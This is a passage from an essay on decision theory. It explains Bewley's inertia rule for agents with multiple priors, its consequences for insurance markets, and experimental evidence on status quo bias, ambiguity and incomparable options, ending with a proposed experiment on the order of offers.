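
V(x) = the minimum over p in P of E_p[u(x) − u(ω)].

The endowment scores zero, so this trader gives it up only for something better under every prior. In the example, the farmer's gain is smallest under the prior 0.6, and the farmer stops trading at about (13.85, 6.15). A trader who uses the ordinary worst-case ranking, without reference to the endowment, insures fully and ends with (10, 10).

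### How much uncertainty stops insurance

The farmer and the hotel owner would accept full insurance if their priors ranged only from 0.42 to 0.58. Dana and Riedel find a similar threshold in a model with two traders over many dates. Each trader's income has two fluctuating parts, and one trader's gain from either part is the other's loss.

Both parts change each period by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The traders agree that the changes in the first part average zero, which makes it a risk in Knight's sense. For the second part, they consider every average from −κ to κ, so κ measures how uncertain they are. In every equilibrium they insure the first part completely, because they share the same probabilities for it. What happens to the second depends on κ:

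- If κ is at most 1, full insurance of both parts is an equilibrium with inertia.
- If κ is above 1, full insurance violates inertia.
- If κ is at least 1, there is an equilibrium with inertia in which the traders do not insure the second part at all.

The threshold comes from comparing the loss from bearing risk with the expected gain under the most optimistic prior. After t periods, the two parts together have a variance of 2t. At the model's level of risk aversion, bearing that risk is as bad as a certain loss of t dollars, half the variance. Under the most optimistic prior, the second part is expected to bring in κ × t dollars. If κ is above 1, the trader would rather keep both parts under that prior than give them up for a steady income. The inertia rule then forbids full insurance, however attractive it is under the other priors.

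A threshold of 1 is high, since traders must take seriously an average change as large as one standard deviation. The threshold is lower for less risk-averse traders. If their risk aversion is half as strong, full insurance fails once κ exceeds 0.5.

Inertia leaves infinitely many equilibria close to full insurance when κ is below 1, and infinitely many close to the equilibrium with no insurance of the second part when κ is 1 or more. Interest rates can also differ between equilibria, so knowing everyone's beliefs, tastes and endowments would not be enough to predict the rates.

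Traders who follow the worst-case ranking insure both parts fully at any κ. In the 2010 version of the paper, Dana and Riedel tentatively apply this to bank regulation. A rule that lets a bank trade only if the trade improves its position in every stress test resembles the inertia rule and could dry up markets. They think a worst-case measure of risk would work better, but they call for more research.

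The missing insurance does not give a broker the opportunity that Wentworth and Lorell describe. Equilibria in these markets are *efficient*, meaning that any redistribution that makes one trader better off, by that trader's own unanimity ranking, fails to be at least as good for some other trader. If the farmer has (13, 7) and the hotel owner (7, 13), a broker can't propose a further exchange that both would accept, and so can't earn a fee. John and David, by contrast, left a gain untaken that both of them recognised.

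### Starting points and the order of trades

The outcome in these markets depends on endowments. If the farmer starts with (12, 8) and the hotel owner with (8, 12), they do not trade. Their starting position is already an equilibrium, and Dana and Riedel cite a proof by Rigotti and Shannon that in such cases it is the only equilibrium with inertia. If the farmer and hotel owner each start with (10, 10), they stay fully insured. Their beliefs, tastes and combined wealth are the same in both cases.

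This differs from dependence on the order of trades, because traders in these models make all their exchanges at once, at one set of prices, and compare the result with their original endowment.

Order matters if the farmer and the hotel owner trade in rounds and the status quo moves. Suppose the farmer starts with (16, 4) and the hotel owner with (4, 16). If a broker first proposes (13, 7) for the farmer and (7, 13) for the hotel owner, both accept. They then reject (12, 8) and (8, 12), because the farmer would lose at the prior 0.6 and the hotel owner at 0.4. If the broker reverses the order, they accept (12, 8) and (8, 12) and then reject the other division, so they keep whichever improvement comes first, as with open swaps to R and D.

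## People offered swaps: what the experiments show

People often refuse an even swap, as Bewley's agent does, and several experiments suggest that some refuse because they cannot compare the options. There is less evidence that people follow the inertia rule from one trade to the next.

### Mugs and candy bars

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave each person in one group a coffee mug and offered to exchange it for a candy bar. A second group received candy bars and could exchange them for mugs. A third group started with neither and chose one. The third group split roughly evenly, but about 90% of the people in each of the first two groups kept what they had.

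If the choosers' tastes were typical and ownership made no difference, about half of each group would have traded. Someone who cannot compare a mug with a candy bar would keep whichever one they were given, just as Bewley's agent keeps R or D. But loss aversion predicts the same behaviour, and so does indifference, since someone who likes both equally has no reason to trade. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, call Knetsch's discovery important but dispute that loss aversion explains it.

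### Prices from people who own nothing

One way to separate caution from loss aversion is to question people who have nothing to lose. In a study in the supplement to *Choices without preferences*, 470 business school undergraduates looked at a picture of a university mug. Each then completed one of four sentences with a sum of money:

| Imagined situation | Sentence | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
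| Owns the mug | I would sell it for any amount above… | $11.23 |
| Could buy the mug | I would buy it for any amount below… | $7.02 |
| Chooses between mug and money | I would take the money for any amount above… | $9.50 |
| Chooses between mug and money | I would take the mug for any amount below… | $7.36 |

The gap of $4.21 between sellers and buyers is the usual endowment effect. The choosers also show a gap, of $2.14, although they own neither the mug nor the money. Loss aversion does not predict this, because a chooser gains something either way. Complete preferences do not predict it either, because a person who can rank the mug against every sum of money has a single switching point and should give it in response to both sentences.

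Incomplete preferences can explain the gap. Someone who thinks the mug is worth between $7 and $10 may commit to the money only above $10, and to the mug only below $7. The wording came from a study of vague words, in which Italian participants put the shortest "tall" man at 181.5 centimetres on average and the tallest "not tall" man at 160.5. People seem reluctant to apply either description to the heights in between.

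The study supports caution about committing oneself, but it doesn't test the inertia rule, which requires a status quo. The answers were hypothetical, and each person completed only one sentence, so the gap is between groups.

The study also does not rule out loss aversion as a further cause, since the gap was about twice as large for sellers and buyers as for choosers. That difference was not statistically significant, as one at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if ownership had no effect on the gap (p = 0.079).

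### Letting a coin decide

The mug study concerns tastes, but Bewley's agent is unsure only of the odds. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked for indecision about odds by letting people leave the choice to chance. Participants could win 15 euros if a ball of their chosen colour came out of an urn. One urn held 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. The other had a known mixture, which changed by five balls at a time over 21 decisions. Each time, participants could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a random device picked one with equal probability.

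An agent with a single prior is indifferent at most once, because each step changes the known chance of winning by five percentage points. An agent whose priors for the unknown urn run from 0.33 to 0.47 cannot compare the urns when the known chance is 35%, 40% or 45%, so it might use the random device three times. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of their 55 participants for choosing a clearly worse option at one of the extremes. Of the rest, 48% used the random device at least twice.

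People might also do this because they make mistakes or don't notice small differences. To check, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure 7.50 euros for a new group, and 90% of that group used the random device at most once.

Another group could win 20 euros from the unknown urn and still 15 from the known one. If participants value money linearly, the larger prize should move the range of incomparable chances from 33–47% to about 44–63%. Participants did use the device significantly more often when the known chance was 55% or 60%. They also used it more often overall, 2.6 times on average instead of 2.1, but that increase was not statistically significant.

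The random device was neither a status quo nor a default, so neither can explain these results. But some people may simply like to randomise. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) ran another experiment to separate this motive from incomplete preferences. Among the people whose behaviour needed explaining, about half acted as if they had incomplete preferences and about a third as if they liked randomising. The rest fitted both descriptions. Further tests ruled out regret. *Difficult Decisions* likewise found that when expected utility with a single prior could not explain people's choices, more general models of complete preferences usually could not either.

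### Ten cents to switch

To test inertia, an experimenter has to give people a status quo. In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, Sautua (2016) randomly gave each participant one of two similar gambles and offered a small bonus for switching to the other. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*, Sautua (2016) repeated the test but let participants choose which gamble they started with.

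In the later experiment, participants in the known-odds group picked one of two ten-sided dice and five winning numbers, and a winning roll paid $10. In the unknown-odds group, they picked a colour and one of two bags, each containing ten red and blue balls in a mixture that only an assistant knew. Switching to the other die or bag paid an extra ten cents. The share who refused to switch was:

| How people got the original gamble | Known odds | Unknown odds |
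|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 31% | 49% |
| Own choice | 47% | 61% |

The bonus rules out ties. Transaction costs are also an unlikely explanation, because participants in the later experiment ticked a box on a form whether they kept their gamble or switched.

Bewley's agent would switch dice, because both give the same known chance of winning, so Sautua proposes regret as the explanation for refusals with known odds. People may expect to feel worse about losing after a switch than about losing with their original gamble. Regret could affect both groups, so Sautua attributes only the additional refusals with unknown odds to indecision. These were 18 percentage points in one experiment and 14 in the other. For Bewley's agent, ten cents is worth one percentage point of the chance to win $10. It refuses to switch if any of its priors puts the original bag's chance of winning more than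 one point above the other bag's.

The earlier study concludes that regret and indecision are equally important. The evidence for indecision is inconclusive, because the 14-point difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.078, one-sided). The odds were also not entirely unknown, because the assistant set the number of red balls in each bag by drawing a number from 0 to 10 in front of the participants. Anyone who thought this through would give each bag a 50% chance of winning and take the bonus. Sautua uses this reasoning to predict how an agent with the worst-case ranking would behave, but still predicts that Bewley's agent will refuse. Some of the additional refusals may therefore come from participants' difficulty with two-stage chances.

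In a second offer, participants in the later experiment could trade their chosen gamble and any bonus for a bet on both dice or both bags, with a prize of $5 for each success. An agent that kept its original bag because it might be the better one should refuse this offer too, since the split bet is worse under any prior that favours the original bag. Yet 20 of the 30 people who had refused to switch bags split their bet, as did 13 of the 24 who had refused to switch dice. No major theory that Sautua considers predicts both choices.

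People who faced several offers in a row refused one incomparable gamble and then accepted another, perhaps because splitting the bet made them less likely to win nothing. This counts against the inertia rule as a description of how people respond to a series of offers.

In the last stage, the bag group said what they would do if one practice draw from each bag gave different results. The dice group answered a similar question, in which one die had a 60% chance of winning and the other 40%. In the bag group, 76% stayed with their previous choice whichever bag the draws favoured, compared with 35% of the dice group who stayed whichever die had the better odds. Inertia was stronger with unknown odds at this stage too, even among people who had just split their bets.

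### A direct comparison with loss aversion

In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, Maltz and Romagnoli (2015) tested Bewley's explanation against loss aversion. Their 143 participants first compared a gamble that paid $10 or $4 with 15 alternatives. They then received that gamble and were offered the same alternatives as swaps. The odds were known when the bag held 50 chips of each colour, and unknown when its mixture depended on the decimals of a stock index that day. The table shows how much more often people chose the original gamble once they owned it.

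| Gamble owned | Alternatives | Increase, in percentage points | Loss aversion predicts | Bewley predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds | Known odds | 4 (not significant) | an increase | no increase |
| Known odds | Unknown odds | 12 | an increase | an increase |
| Unknown odds | Known odds | 10 | an increase | an increase |
| Unknown odds | Unknown odds | 1 (not significant) | an increase | an increase |

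Bewley's theory is right in three of the four cases, and loss aversion is right in two. A general reluctance to pay attention or make an effort would also have produced an increase in all four.

The last row shows a serious failure of Bewley's theory. Maltz and Romagnoli show that, if the agent's priors are symmetric around even odds, the theory predicts the strongest bias when both gambles have unknown odds. They suggest that people have trouble comparing options of different kinds, and that two gambles with unknown odds are similar enough to compare.

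Sautua did find inertia when both gambles had known odds, and more when both had unknown odds. The size of the offers may explain why these results differ from Maltz and Romagnoli's. Sautua offered ten cents to switch, while successive alternatives in their experiment differed by 50 cents in expected payoff. A reluctance worth 20 cents would stop people from switching in Sautua's experiments but could be hard to detect in Maltz and Romagnoli's. However, Maltz and Romagnoli calculate that they would have detected loss aversion as strong as that found in earlier work.

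### Too many options, too little attention

People may also keep the status quo because choosing is hard. Dean (2008), in *Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets*, had participants pick one of three lotteries. Two were so poor that almost everyone picked the third, which then became the status quo in a new menu. Participants knew the odds and received real payments.

In one experiment, the status quo was a lottery that paid $4 with a probability of 80% and $20 otherwise, and the menus contained 3, 12 or 20 lotteries. Of the 35 participants, 17 chose consistently across the three menus, 13 were inconsistent only because they moved to the status quo as the menu grew, and 5 were inconsistent in other ways. When the same lottery was not the status quo, only 2 of 16 people moved to it as the menu grew.

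Incomparability could explain this if the larger menus contained lotteries that were harder to compare. Dean tested that possibility by adding only bad options. When people chose between the $4-or-$20 lottery and one that paid $4 or $9 with equal probability, the status quo made little difference: 47% chose the riskier lottery when it was the status quo, and 37% chose it when the other one was. With ten more lotteries on the menu, each plainly worse than one of the original two, all 19 participants chose the riskier lottery when it was the status quo, compared with 10 of 20 when it was not.

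Bewley's agent would ignore the ten bad lotteries, so Dean attributes the change to information overload. Gerasimou also acknowledges that a model based on one fixed, incomplete ranking cannot explain why people more often avoid choosing when the menu is larger.

In small menus, making a lottery the status quo could even make people less likely to choose it. Dean added a lottery that paid $3 with 80% probability and $23 otherwise. When the $4-or-$20 lottery became the status quo, the share of participants choosing it fell from 52% to 32%, while the share choosing the new lottery rose from 15% to 44%. The fall is only marginally significant, but neither inertia nor Masatlioglu and Ok's theory can explain it. In their theory, anyone who would choose a lottery without a status quo keeps it once it is the status quo. Dean suggests that a risky status quo makes people more willing to take risks.

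Dean suggests presenting a large menu as a series of smaller choices to reduce overload. For an agent with a moving status quo, though, the outcome would then depend on the order of the choices.

Inattention can produce inertia even without a long menu. Khaw and Zorrilla (2018), in *Deeper Habits*, asked people to buy or decline individual assets, with no switching costs and all the relevant information on view. Participants still based their decisions partly on their past choices. Khaw and Zorrilla argue that people save mental effort by not reconsidering every decision. Such a person might miss an offer that is better under every prior and that Bewley's agent would accept.

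### The missing test of offer order

None of these experiments compares what people end up with when they are offered the same swaps in different orders. Knetsch's comes closest, if the original gift counts as a first offer. Most people kept whichever item they received first, the mug or the candy bar. But they never decided whether to accept that first item, and the result doesn't show why they kept it.

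The weather example suggests a better test. Participants would start with a sure $10 and receive two offers in turn. A red ticket pays $16 if a ball drawn from an urn is red and $8 if it is black, and a black ticket does the reverse. Half of the participants would see the red ticket first, and the rest would see the black ticket first. To break ties, the second ticket would pay 50 cents more for either colour. One urn would hold exactly 50 red balls out of 100, and the other an unknown number from 40 to 60.

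| How the participant decides | Final ticket, 50 red balls | Final ticket, 40 to 60 red balls |
|---|---|---|
| Single prior | the one offered second | the one offered second, or the same colour in both orders |
| Worst-case ranking | the one offered second | the one offered second |
| Bewley's inertia rule | the one offered second | the one offered first |
| Losses count double | the one offered first | the one offered first |

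With 50 red balls, both tickets have the same chances and the second pays more, so Bewley's agent switches. Someone who counts losses double refuses to switch from red to black, because the $7.50 they would lose if the ball is red outweighs the $8.50 they would gain if it is black.

With 40 to 60 red balls, Bewley's agent keeps its first ticket because the other is worth $1.10 less at one end of that range. A person with a single prior never keeps the first ticket in both orders. If they put the chance of red between about 47% and 53%, they always take the second ticket. Otherwise, they end with the same colour in either order.

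Regret might also lead people to keep the first ticket, but it should do so with both urns, so the evidence for Bewley's rule would be the difference between the urns in how often people keep it. A final offer of a sure $15 would beat every ticket under every prior, so refusing it would identify participants who had stopped paying attention.

An experiment with the same urn could test whether people apply inertia to single trades or to plans. Participants would start with the red ticket and could swap it for the black one, knowing that they could then swap the black one for a red ticket that paid a dollar more. As with R, D and R+, Bewley's agent would make both trades only if it applied inertia to plans.
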